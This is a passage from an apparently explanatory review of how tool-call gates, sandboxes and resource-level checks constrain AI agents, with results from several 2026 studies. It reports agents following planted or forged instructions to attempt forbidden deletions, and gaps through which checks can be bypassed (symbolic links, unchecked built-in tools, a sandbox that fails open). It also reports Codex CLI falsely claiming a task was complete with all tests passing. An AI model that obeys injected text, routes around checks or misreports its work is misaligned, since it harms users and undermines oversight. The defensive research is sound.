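and an expansion otherwise. Progent can't test every possible call, so it translates both policies into logical formulas. For each tool, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether such formulas can be true) checks whether all arguments allowed by *P′* are also allowed by *P*. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. Permission to forward the inbox would be an expansion, so the planted text can't add it silently.

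Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. Both tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and an approver that accepted every policy expansion, chosen to represent a careless user. Because the approver never refused an expansion the solver flagged, the results mostly measure how well the model chose its rules and provide little evidence about the comparison of policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

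*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent checks only tool calls, so it misses attacks that change what the agent tells the user, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation, and also concede that a user who approves a bad expansion of the policy undermines the protection.

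### In a gateway

A gateway is a separate server that receives tool calls and forwards the permitted ones. Because the check runs there rather than on the agent's machine, an agent that can edit its harness's settings still can't edit the rules unless it also has a credential for administering the gateway. One gateway can also serve many agents built on different harnesses.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes Amazon's version, AgentCore Gateway, and the policy engine that makes its decisions. Administrators write policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, or generate them from ordinary English. The gateway blocks any call that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. A policy can depend on the user's role as recorded in a signed login token, the arguments of the call, or the time of day. For example, a rule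 can allow clinicians to reschedule appointments only for patients in their own panel.

The same page warns against letting every call run with the agent's own permissions. If the gateway passes on the user's identity, the service behind it can apply that user's existing limits. The gateway can also store each tool's credentials and use them on the agent's behalf, so there are fewer copies for an agent to find.

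Administrators can first run the policy engine in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but the gateway does not block anything based on those policies until someone turns enforcement on.

AWS claims that external authorisation at the gateway, combined with the user's identity and human review, enforces bounded autonomy "at the tool layer". The claim is limited to that layer, and the gateway checks only calls that go through it. For example, the office agent's `delete_directory` could be a tool behind the gateway, while `run_command` is built into the harness and runs on the local machine. The gateway would then apply its rule about the accounts to `delete_directory` but would never receive calls to `run_command`.

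Shi and colleagues ran into this limit with one of Progent's two modes. Developers can build Progent into the agent, where it can check built-in tools too. Users can instead leave the agent's code alone and route its traffic through a Progent server outside the harness. This second mode is easier to install, but the same policy protects less there because it can't cover built-in tools that bypass the external interface.

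### In the operating system's sandbox

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. The limits apply when the program tries to open a file or make a connection, so they don't depend on how the command is worded. A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions distinguishes what an agent can touch from when it must ask for permission. A sandbox controls what the agent can touch, and its limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

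Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox built from the operating system's own tools, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Anthropic, every process a command starts inherits the same limits. Network traffic goes through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and allows connections only to approved domains. If the office company made /records/2025 read-only in the sandbox, `run_command` could still read last year's accounts but could not delete them.

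This sandbox confines the shell but not Claude Code's built-in file tools, which can reach the same files. The University of Vermont warns that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. To protect the accounts from both, a company needs a restriction in the sandbox and a rule for the editing tool.

Users can also easily believe that the sandbox is running when it isn't. According to the unofficial Claude Almanac, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. For organisations that rely on the sandbox for security, Anthropic provides a setting that makes this a hard failure. Users can also set particular commands to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code still applies its deny rules to commands that it can't run in the sandbox, but those rules have the weaknesses of any check on command text.

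Sandboxes also offer only coarse control. A sandbox can allow or block a connection to the bank, but it can't enforce a spending limit on payments made over that connection. It also has no record that the finance manager approved the deletion of some old drafts. The office company could solve the second problem by making all of /records read-only to the shell and running `delete_directory` outside the sandbox, behind the gate. The agent could then delete drafts only through `delete_directory`, which would require a token.

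### Tether and policies for a general shell

In a call to `delete_directory`, the tool's name identifies the operation and the path identifies the target. Most policy systems for agents, including Progent, rely on calls having this form. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) explains why shell commands are harder to check. A short command can start a script that reads dozens of files and contacts several servers, and the command's text may show none of this. Running the command to find out could cause the damage the policy is meant to prevent.

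Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system. It records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system when it opens a file or sends data. It also holds each outgoing network request at a proxy. Tether uses these records to infer a sequence of abstract actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload, and checks each against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the temporary layer and any request it is still holding.

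The policy can also depend on where data came from. Each file *r* has a label σ(*r*), for instance Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and the agent's context has a label *T*. When the agent reads *r*, the context's label becomes

*T* ⊔ σ(*r*)

where ⊔ gives the stricter of the two labels. When a command copies one file to another, the copy takes on the original's label. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may upload a harmless status report to an outside site but may not upload a sensitive inventory. Tether allows the first upload of the report. After the agent copies the inventory into the report, Tether refuses an upload command that is identical, character for character, to the one it allowed before. A gate that looks only at the command has no way to tell the two apart.

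Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved, among other things, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal, and that a refused action leaves all labels unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy from their experiments. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, data labelled Secret never enters its context. These guarantees hold for action sequences of any length, so they are much stronger than any test result.

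But these guarantees are about abstract actions, and the proofs don't establish that Tether correctly translates what a real program does into reads, copies and uploads. If the translation misses a copy, the inventory can still leave the machine even though every theorem remains true. The proofs also assume that the operating system, the tracing and the proxy work, and that someone has labelled the sensitive files correctly.

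Sistla and colleagues relied on testing to check the translation. They generated random sequences of file operations with known effects and compared Tether's results with the correct ones. They also had a model try to get past the monitor in a simulated environment. The tests exposed gaps, and after repairs over three versions the model's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero. This is useful evidence, but it has the same limit as the work of Anderson's tiger teams.

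The main experiment replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7 percent). A company should expect worse results, because the experiment included only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, and because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy by trying it on benchmark runs.

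Many runs were excluded. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2 percent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other required a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious, which they believe no formal monitor can make. A further 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can intercept these operations, but for now it can only prohibit them altogether.

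A check that works from system calls can detect that an agent opened a file, but not whether the agent used the contents. This led to 17 of the 74 false alarms. In these cases, a command such as a broad text search opened files labelled Sensitive or Secret, and Tether treated their contents as used and blocked later actions.

Sistla and colleagues ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command, on the same runs. It caught 91.6 percent of the harmful runs with its default rules and 89.2 percent when given Tether's policy as text. The comparison favours Tether because it uses only runs that Tether can model. It still illustrates the difficulty with shells, because Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, where the command line didn't show what the script would do.

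### At the resource

Of the five positions, only the service that holds the resource receives every request. If the office company's file server blocks deletion of /records/2025, the block applies whether the request came from `delete_directory`, the shell or someone who logged in with a stray password. The Azure locks described earlier work at this position, as does the deletion delay that Railway extended to its programming interface.

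However, the check has to apply to every credential, including an administrator's. The company could require a token for any deletion in the folder, whoever requests it, and deny everyone who uses the agent's machine permission to change that rule.

The service's weakness is that it has little information about the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that the program choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be separate. The file server might receive only a request from the office agent's account to delete some drafts, with nothing to show whether the request came from the finance manager's instructions or from a planted document. An authorisation token carries the missing information to the server, which can verify the token as a gate in the harness would.

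A service also loses control of data once it has allowed a read. If the agent is allowed to read the accounts to answer a question, the file server will send them, and it can't stop the agent from later putting them in an email. Preventing that leak requires a check on outgoing data in the harness, the mail service or the network.

### Combining positions

It makes sense to combine these positions, because each lacks something that another has. Google Cloud already does this when it requires permission both to call a tool and to use the underlying resource. Silverlock proposes a more elaborate combination for Cloudflare, with one check in the harness and another in the network. The harness check can tell a read from an update and examine the arguments. The network check can often inspect only the destination, but it covers connections made by any program whose traffic the company routes through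 it. A fault in the harness should therefore leave the network check in place.

Both checks start from a limit that the system sets before the agent begins. To set it, the system takes an approved template for the task and removes anything that the user or the agent's own account isn't allowed to do. The limit can only shrink during the task. When the agent requests protected data, the harness holds the reply until every checking point has confirmed the tighter limit, and withholds it if any confirmation doesn't arrive. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet.

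For example, the finance agent is at first allowed to contact a payment processor's support desk. When it requests the processor's confidential report, the system withdraws that permission before releasing the report to the model. If the agent then follows an instruction planted in a ledger and tries to attach the account history to a support case, the harness blocks the call, and the network blocks a direct connection to the same destination.

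This is a vendor's design, which Silverlock illustrates with a worked example, not test results. Silverlock acknowledges that its guarantee depends on nothing bypassing the two checks, and that both rely on the same record of the task's limits. The checks are therefore less independent than they look, because an error in that record would make both wrong.

Combining checks also means writing the same rule in several forms. The harness may protect a path, while the sandbox protects a mounted folder and the file server protects an object with an internal number. Zhou and Zhang stress that a restriction has to keep its meaning as it passes from one interface to another. If the company moves the accounts and updates only the harness, the sandbox will still protect the old folder, which is now empty.

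A company that can't build all of this has to choose based on the harm it wants to prevent. The file server is the best single place for a check against deleting the accounts, because it also covers deletions made through the shell or with a stray password. A check against sending the accounts to a stranger belongs where messages and connections leave the system, since a file server check is nearly useless for this if the agent needs to read the accounts.

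## What do tests of gates and written rules show?

In two studies from October and November 2026, gates blocked every forbidden request on their lists. Most of that result was certain in advance, because the code had no way to let such a request through. The tests are more informative about how often agents try forbidden requests, which happened in 5 of 90 runs in one study and in nearly every trial with some models in the other. It is much less clear how much a written rule adds to a gate, partly because a faulty script spoiled the best-designed experiment on the question.

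### A rules file at four boundaries

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) examined whether a rules file in a code repository works as a security control or only as advice. Dhuri pre-registered the study by depositing the hypotheses, scoring code and verdict criteria in a public archive before the first scored run.

Three coding agents took part in the security tests: Claude Code, Codex CLI, and the harness OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. They worked in small repositories that Dhuri had built around four boundaries:

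- **A refused request.** The service turns down the approved request. The documentation describes an older route, marked "do not use", that would finish the job.
- **A destructive shortcut.** The agent's credential doesn't work. A more powerful one is in a file the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrative request.
- **A planted instruction.** Something the agent reads tells it to send its credential to another address.
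- **A planted package.** A file recommends an invented software package for a job that needs no extra software.

The service was a local imitation and the credentials were made up. Each boundary appeared in five repositories, and each agent worked in each repository with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rule. This gave 15 runs per condition at each boundary. The basic rules file had 278 words, and Dhuri added a rule about the boundary being tested, which brought it to around 300.

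For every boundary except the package, Dhuri also wrote a gate, which is a filter between the agent and the service with a fixed list of forbidden requests. The gates used no language model. Each gate blocked and logged any request on its list and told the agent that a gate had blocked it. Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts, so the study can't show what the prompts would have stopped.

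The plan was to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, to compare the same agents on the same tasks with only the rules file, only the gate, both, or neither. But Dhuri's script ran these two conditions only with the gate, and Dhuri did not notice until 12 November, more than two weeks after the runs. The neutral-file condition ran only without the gate, as planned.

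### Five attempts in ninety runs

The table gives the number of runs in which an agent made the forbidden request.

| Boundary | No file, with gate | Rules file, with gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive shortcut | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

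The gate blocked all eleven forbidden requests in the five gated runs. One agent kept trying and sent seven of them. Without a gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused them in 3 of those. The package boundary had no gate in any condition. One agent added the invented package there in 1 of the 15 runs with the neutral file, and no agent did so in the other two conditions.

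OpenCode with DeepSeek made all five attempts with the gate in place and six of the seven without it. Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in their 60 gated runs. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which agents took part, and without OpenCode there would have been no attempts for the gate to block.

The difference between three attempts and two is not evidence for or against the rules file. Dhuri's registered criteria required at least 20 runs per condition, so the study reached no verdict on any of the hypotheses about the boundaries. A count of zero in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 percent.

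The difference between 5 in 90 with the gate and 7 in 45 without it also doesn't show that the gate discouraged attempts. The two conditions used different files, and the ungated runs all came later. After its first refusal, an agent behind the gate knew the gate existed and could give up or try again. In one repository, the gate also removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it.

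A secondary measure gives the clearest sign that the rules file changed an agent's behaviour. In the destructive-shortcut test, OpenCode sent the service a credential it had found in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which prohibited using any credential not given for the task, OpenCode tried to use one in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the request. The gate's list covered only certain requests, so the agent could have used a found credential for any others. The rule therefore seems to have prevented something that the gate didn't check. But the result comes from one agent with five runs per condition, and Dhuri treats it as a question for the next study.

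The rules file did not make agents more likely to ask permission. They asked a person before the destructive request in 8 of 15 runs with the file and in 11 of 15 without any file.

Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice, but acknowledges that "advice" is an interpretation of the data and not a category defined in advance. The boundary tests alone would only weakly support this conclusion. The main part of the study, in which four agents read the same file and one reacted very differently, supports it better.

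### An agent that followed the file and failed the task

In the main part, the agents did ordinary programming tasks, and Dhuri scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also took part here, but its prepaid credit ran out before it finished. Codex CLI passed 99.0 percent of the hidden tests without a file, 100 percent with the neutral file and 67.7 percent with the rules file. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points between no file and the rules file.

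The drop came from a line in the file about requests that a program may send twice, such as a payment that it retries after a lost reply. Under this rule, the agent had to require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeat. The file also contained instructions to implement exactly what the task specified and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI required the key in parts of the program where the task hadn't mentioned it. The hidden tests sent requests without a key, so the program rejected them.

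In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but a user who relied on the report would have received a program that didn't do what the task asked.

Dhuri wrote both the file and the hidden tests and had not noticed that two of the file's rules could conflict. Codex CLI's reading of the rules is defensible, and a clearer line might have avoided the loss. The loss occurred in 6 of 12 small repositories, each run once with one version of the agent. The study also had little chance to show a benefit from the file, because Dhuri found no real bugs of the kinds it checked for, with or without the file.

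Still, the result has some precedent. Dhuri cites a study by Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. The project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

A rules file can cause these side effects because it is in the context at every step, so a badly worded line can affect work unrelated to security. A gate that blocks a few specific requests can't change how an agent writes a payment function. But Dhuri's gate worked because each boundary was simple enough to list beforehand, and it would not have blocked a harmful request missing from the list.

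### When models nearly always try

Dhuri's gate rarely had anything to block. In Leong's token test, a forged note led three of four models to attempt a deletion almost every time, and the harness refused every call without a token. Leong ran 316 to 450 trials in each condition.

GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4 percent of trials, and GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it in every trial. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. For the other three models, when the deletion was authorised, it went through in 97.5 to 98.2 percent of trials.

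This test's description doesn't make clear whether the models had received the advisory message about needing a token, and a later correction describes the attempt rates as "ungated". The figures therefore show that these models would follow the forged note, but not that they ignored an explicit instruction about tokens.

Leong built a second check on the text entering the model's context. Each genuine memory record carries a message authentication code, and the harness discards any record whose code is missing or wrong. If this works, the model never reads the forged note. The check on calls still applies if a bad instruction arrives another way, such as in a tool's result.

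Leong tested four models with both checks active, using forged instructions that arrived through three channels. Each combination of model and channel had 150 trials, and no forbidden deletion took effect in any of the 1,800. In 600 separate trials with a valid token, the models made the authorised deletion 599 times. The deletions were simulated, and a trial counted as a success if the model called the tool and the check allowed the call, so the results don't show whether the user's whole task was finished.

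A larger simulation shows why checking incoming text may not be enough. Leong gave 37 models prepared conversations that already contained a forged instruction, then repeated the test with a notice in place of the unverified text. The average rate of forbidden calls fell from 45.2 to 2.5 percent. When the forged text was in a memory record or a tool result, removing it stopped every forbidden call across 10,245 responses.

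The remaining 2.5 percent came from conversations that still seemed to call for the deletion after the forged text was removed, such as a general request to go ahead with scheduled maintenance. In one of these scenarios, GPT-4o-mini made the deletion call every time. A check on incoming text can't catch this, because the text that was left was harmless and genuine. The simulation had no gate on tool calls, but one that required a token would have blocked these calls too. The 41,455 responses came from only 44 distinct prompts, so they show more about how consistently each model responds than about the range of attacks.

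### A sandbox with real files

Leong's most complete test used real files in a sandbox, so a wrong decision by the gate would delete something. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each went through nine scenarios 50 times, for 1,350 trials in total. In the scenarios that reached a model, the harness returned any refusal to the model, which could try again within a limit of three calls. Leong compared the files before and after each trial, so the result didn't depend on the gate's log.

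| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned memory record | 750 | All rejected before the model ran |
| Genuine record requests a deletion, but no token exists | 150 | 123 attempts, all refused |
| Genuine record requests a deletion outside the token's scope | 108 | 83 attempts outside the scope, all refused |
| Genuine record requests a deletion inside the token's scope | 42 | Deletions allowed |
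| Owner has approved a deletion | 150 | At least one approved deletion in 120 trials |
| Task needs no deletion | 150 | A few unrequested attempts, all refused |

No file outside a token's scope disappeared in any trial. The gate's log matched the comparison of files in all 600 trials that reached a model.

The test harness's limit on reply length, not the gate, was the main reason that only 120 of the 150 trials had an approved deletion. The harness limited each reply to 500 tokens, the small units of text that models produce, which cut off many of Claude Sonnet 5's replies. When Leong raised the limit to 4,096, the number of trials with an approved deletion rose to 144.

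Of the 83 attempts outside the scope, 34 used a path that went through a symbolic link inside the permitted folder to a protected folder elsewhere. This is the mismatch between names and objects that Commey described. Leong ran two versions of the path check on every attempt, one that checked only the text of the path and one that followed links first. The text-only version would have allowed all 34, while the version that followed links refused them all.

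Leong calculated that a harness relying on the text-only check would have deleted files outside the scope in 28 of the 36 trials of this kind. The test therefore distinguished a working check from one that only looked right. An earlier version of Leong's own system had used the text-only check.

### What "zero by construction" means

Dhuri describes the number of forbidden requests that succeed behind the gate as zero "by construction", and Leong uses the same phrase for executions without a token. Both mean that the code fixes the result. If a working gate refuses every call that lacks a valid token, no forbidden executions occur, whatever the model does.

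In the formula *N* × *a* × *q* from the first section, a working gate sets *q*, the share of attempts that take effect, to 0 for the calls it covers. The product is then zero for both GPT-5.1, which always attempted the deletion, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which never did, so the two models differ only in their attempts.

Rejecting 150 records with the wrong key shows that the software compares the codes correctly, and testing another thousand would add almost nothing. In the locked-file test, however, two models obeyed a written rule in all 100 sessions but could have broken it in any of them, so each further session would have added information about how often they do.

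The usual statistical margins can mislead here. For the 83 refused attempts outside the scope, Leong gives an upper bound of 3.5 percent on the true success rate, but warns that this treats the attempts as independent. The attempts came from three models and sixteen fixed texts. More fundamentally, an adaptive attacker doesn't choose at random from the kinds of request a researcher included, but learns from each refusal and looks for a case that nobody tested. The sandbox results show that the code handles the listed cases as written, but they don't measure how long it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

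A test that finds no forbidden actions is evidence that the code works only if the test exercises the code's checks. The first version of Leong's sandbox test also found no forbidden deletion in 900 attack trials. Leong re-examined the log and found that no legitimate request had called the deletion tool, so the code that checks a token's scope, expiry and previous use had never determined any outcome. The system had also rejected 300 reused records for having invalid codes, so the checks against reuse had not run either.

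Another of Leong's tests listed 473 attempts to get past the system and counted one success. However, 440 of the attempts never reached the gate, and the test recorded them as blocked anyway. The other 33 did check the code, and one exposed a flaw that let the system accept a record dated in the future as fresh. Leong fixed the flaw, which only someone able to sign records could have exploited. Because so few of the attempts checked the code, the total of 473 is a poor measure of the test's strength.

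Code can also fail to guarantee a rule if it checks the rule in the wrong place. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes an agent whose available tools depended on the system's estimate of the current task phase. This did not reliably enforce a precondition for tools that change data. Checking the precondition whenever the agent called such a tool reliably enforced it, because the check did not depend on that estimate.

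If a gate relies on a model's judgement, its result isn't fixed in advance, so its error rate has to be measured. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested such a gate against prompt injection by running the same episodes with and without it. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 episodes and only with it in 5. In those 5, blocking one action led the agent to take a different harmful one. With another judge model, the gate caused about as many successful attacks as it prevented. A gate with fixed rules can also divert an agent this way, but it will block the new action too if its rules cover it.

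### What Leong did not test

Leong lists many conditions that the sandbox left out. Several would matter to anyone who wanted to use such a system for real work:

- **Stolen keys.** The tests assumed that the key stayed secret, and the prototype has no way to replace or revoke keys over time.
- **Stolen tokens.** A thief could use a valid token for anything within its scope until it expires or someone uses it.
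- **Simultaneous requests.** Leong tested simultaneous reuse of a token on the component that handles tokens, but not in the complete system. The tests also didn't cover changes between the check and the action.
- **More complicated file systems.** The sandbox contained a single symbolic link. It had no chains of links or mounted drives, and its deletion tool never removed a whole folder.
- **Different readings of the same data.** A record might mean one thing to the code that verifies it and another to the code that uses it.
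- **Agents that can issue tokens.** None of the misled programs in the tests had this power.
- **Overload.** A system that refuses whenever a check fails could stop all work if someone flooded it with requests.

Leong's results support the general design of the office agent's gate, but they don't cover deleting whole folders, which the agent does with `delete_directory`. The company would have to test that operation itself.

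The sandbox also had tools that the gate didn't fully cover. The tool for listing files accepted any path without checking that it was in the permitted folder, so the guarantee covers deletion but not reading. In three trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a code execution tool that wasn't on the gate's list. The sandbox returned a dummy result, but in a real system the call might have run without any check.

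### A rule, a gate, both and neither

The missing runs in Dhuri's study would have filled an important gap, because no completed experiment has been found that measures what written rules and gates each contribute. Such an experiment has to give the same agents the same tasks under four conditions: a written rule, a gate, both, and neither. A completed one may well exist, since the literature is growing quickly.

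If the gate covers every forbidden action, it guarantees zero forbidden executions in the condition that combines it with the written rule, so the experiment should measure the rule's other effects. The rule might reduce the number of blocked calls or help the agent choose a permitted route sooner. It might also lead the agent to finish less work, as it did with Codex CLI.

If the gate sometimes makes mistakes, testing the gate and the rule together would also show whether the gate misses the same actions that the rule fails to prevent, which testing each alone can't show.

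Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system by Reshabh Sharma that turns the rules in an instruction file into checks outside the model. With these checks, agents complied in 88.3 percent of cases, compared with 67.0 percent when the same rules were only in the prompt. This is close to a direct comparison of a rule with a gate, and it suggests that translating ordinary written rules into code leaves a good deal of what they require unchecked.

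*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares an agent with no policy, an agent with a policy in its prompt, and a separate model trained to judge proposed calls. Without the policy, the agent made forbidden calls in over 98 percent of episodes designed to provoke them. With the policy in the prompt, the rate was 14.77 percent in one group of domains and 13.16 percent in another. The trained judge reduced these rates to 8.22 and 7.89 percent.

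The judge improved results much less than the written policy did, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. The judge could only accept or reject calls fixed in advance, while an agent that had read the policy could change its plan. The judge is also a model, so its remaining errors don't show how well a gate with fixed rules would work.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found a smaller benefit from a written policy. Agents broke an organisation's policy in 286 of 300 risky cases without it in the prompt, and in 122 of 300 with it. The experiment deliberately withheld facts the agents needed to follow the policy, such as details about people or files. An agent can't obey a rule against sending restricted files if nothing in its context shows which files are restricted. A gate that looks up each file's protection status would have that information. The study also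 tested checks outside the model, but as alternatives to the written policy, not combined with it.

The benefit of a gate depends on which mistakes the agent makes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) applied airline booking rules to recorded runs that had no active gate. The rules would have blocked a call in 24 of 100 runs by Qwen3-235B, and all 24 had ended with an incorrect booking record. They would have blocked a call in only 7 of 200 runs by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Most of that model's mistakes were wrong choices of flight, payment method or passenger details within permitted changes. A rule about which bookings may be changed can't detect those errors.

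## What does a gate cost in blocked work and human attention?

A gate blocks useful work when it refuses an action that should have gone ahead, and it takes up human attention when it interrupts a person to ask for approval. But on one set of airline tasks, agents completed more work with gates than without them. Interruptions are harder to justify than refusals, because people approve nearly every request they see, including most of the dangerous ones.

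### How blocking a call can save a task

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. They ran GPT-4o-mini on each of 50 tasks, five times without gates and five times with four. The gates blocked cancellations the policy forbids, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hadn't read. A run counted as a success only if the booking database ended in the right state.

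The success rate rose from 29.6 percent (74 of 250 runs) to 42.0 percent (105 of 250). When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, it rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent.

Blocking helps here because the airline's tools carry out changes that its policy forbids. In 78 percent of the failures without gates, the database ended up wrong and no tool returned an error. When a gate refuses a change, the database stays as it was and the agent gets a reason, so it can still finish the task correctly, sometimes just by telling the customer no. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five runs from 8.0 percent to 26.0 percent.

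With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. Reddy and colleagues didn't replicate this result, and the 95 percent interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates refused something in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model was still attempting forbidden changes.

Gates add little where a tool already checks its own conditions, as the benchmark's retail tools do, because the agent gets an error anyway. They can still block valid calls by mistake. With gates, retail successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that chance could explain. Much of the loss came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

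Part of the airline gain might come just from making the agent think again. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this on the same airline tasks with GPT-4.1, using a gate that combines code checks with a model's judgement. In a single run of each task, the agent succeeded 50 percent of the time without a gate, 68 percent with code checks alone, and 72 percent with the full gate. When the harness instead sent back every change once, whether or not it was wrong, the agent still succeeded 50 percent of the time, so for GPT-4.1 it mattered which calls the gate sent back. For gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change helped as much as the full gate did.

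Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have produced some of the gain. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on one set of tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

### Where the twelve points came from

If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they refused something. Reddy and colleagues split the 50 tasks accordingly:

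| Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 in which a gate refused a call | 18 of 130 runs | 43 of 130 runs | 19.2 points |
| 24 in which no gate did | 56 of 120 runs | 62 of 120 runs | 5.0 points |

Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall figure:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points

The 5.0 points are probably due to chance, since the gates did nothing in those tasks and the interval runs from −5.0 to 14.2. The gates therefore more likely account for about 10 points than for 12.

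A company can't expect this gain from its own agent, because the gain depends on how many tasks include calls that the gates refuse. If the gates had refused calls in only 5 of the 50 tasks, with the same effect on each, they would have added about 2 points. On eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues had picked because this kind of failure was common in them, the gain was 30.0 points.

### Gate precision

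The precision of a gate is the share of its refusals that are correct. Reddy and colleagues compared each refused call with the reference solution to the task, and counted a refusal as wrong if the reference solution makes that call. They audited the four gates and a fifth that they had left out of the main experiment:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
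| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy fares (the fifth gate) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Record must be read first | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate is as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but 40 of its 42 refusals were wrong. When Reddy and colleagues removed it from the set of five gates, success rose by 3 points.

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered success, and Reddy and colleagues credit it with almost all of the improvement. But success fell by only 2 points, which is weak support for so strong a claim. The perfect score covers only the calls the gate refused, so it doesn't show how many forbidden cancellations, if any, the gate let through.

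A gate that works well with one model may hinder another. GPT-5.2 had fewer successes than before on three tasks in which the gates refused calls. Anyone who changes the model should therefore recheck a sample of refusals.

### The price of refusing too much

Any gate can stop more attacks by refusing more calls. Leong measured an extreme case in 4,500 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each request had a label giving its source, and the strictest setting refused requests based on that label, before the model ran. Attacks succeeded in 18.5 percent of trials without a defence and in none of the 750 trials under the strictest setting. But that setting also refused every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool.

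On the office agent, such a filter would protect the accounts but would also refuse the finance manager's own instruction to delete old drafts. It would score perfectly on a count of blocked attacks, because that count leaves out legitimate requests that were refused.

Over-blocking can also come from using a check on material it wasn't made for. In *Parallax* (2026), another system that checks agents' actions, the strictest configuration blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A small classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in ordinary text caused 14 of these errors, labelling harmless file and email calls as attacks with full confidence. The default configuration sends those types of action to a second evaluator instead, and blocked none of the 50. With so few actions tested, its true rate of over-blocking could still be as high as 7 percent.

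### When the gate itself breaks

The airline gates fail open. If a gate's code crashes, the harness records the error and runs the call, so bugs in the gates don't cause extra refusals. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where the worst result is a wrong entry in a simulated database. It also means the gates block forbidden changes only when their code runs without error.

The office agent's gate should fail closed for the accounts, because wrongly allowing a deletion could destroy a year of records, while wrongly refusing one only delays some tidying up. The same gate could fail open for /tmp/cache, where losing a file would do almost no harm.

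Similar trade-offs arise when the gate works but the agent keeps repeating a refused call. The gate in *Think Before You Act* allows two revisions and then runs the next proposal without checking it. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but it also lets a refused call run if the agent keeps proposing it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges risky calls, is safer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness stops the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session and escalates to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

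A gate can also ask a person when it lacks information. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy that asks the user whenever no rule applies, the classifier fails or its confidence is low. The proxy then doesn't have to allow or block the action by default, but this works only if the user reads the question.

### Approval fatigue

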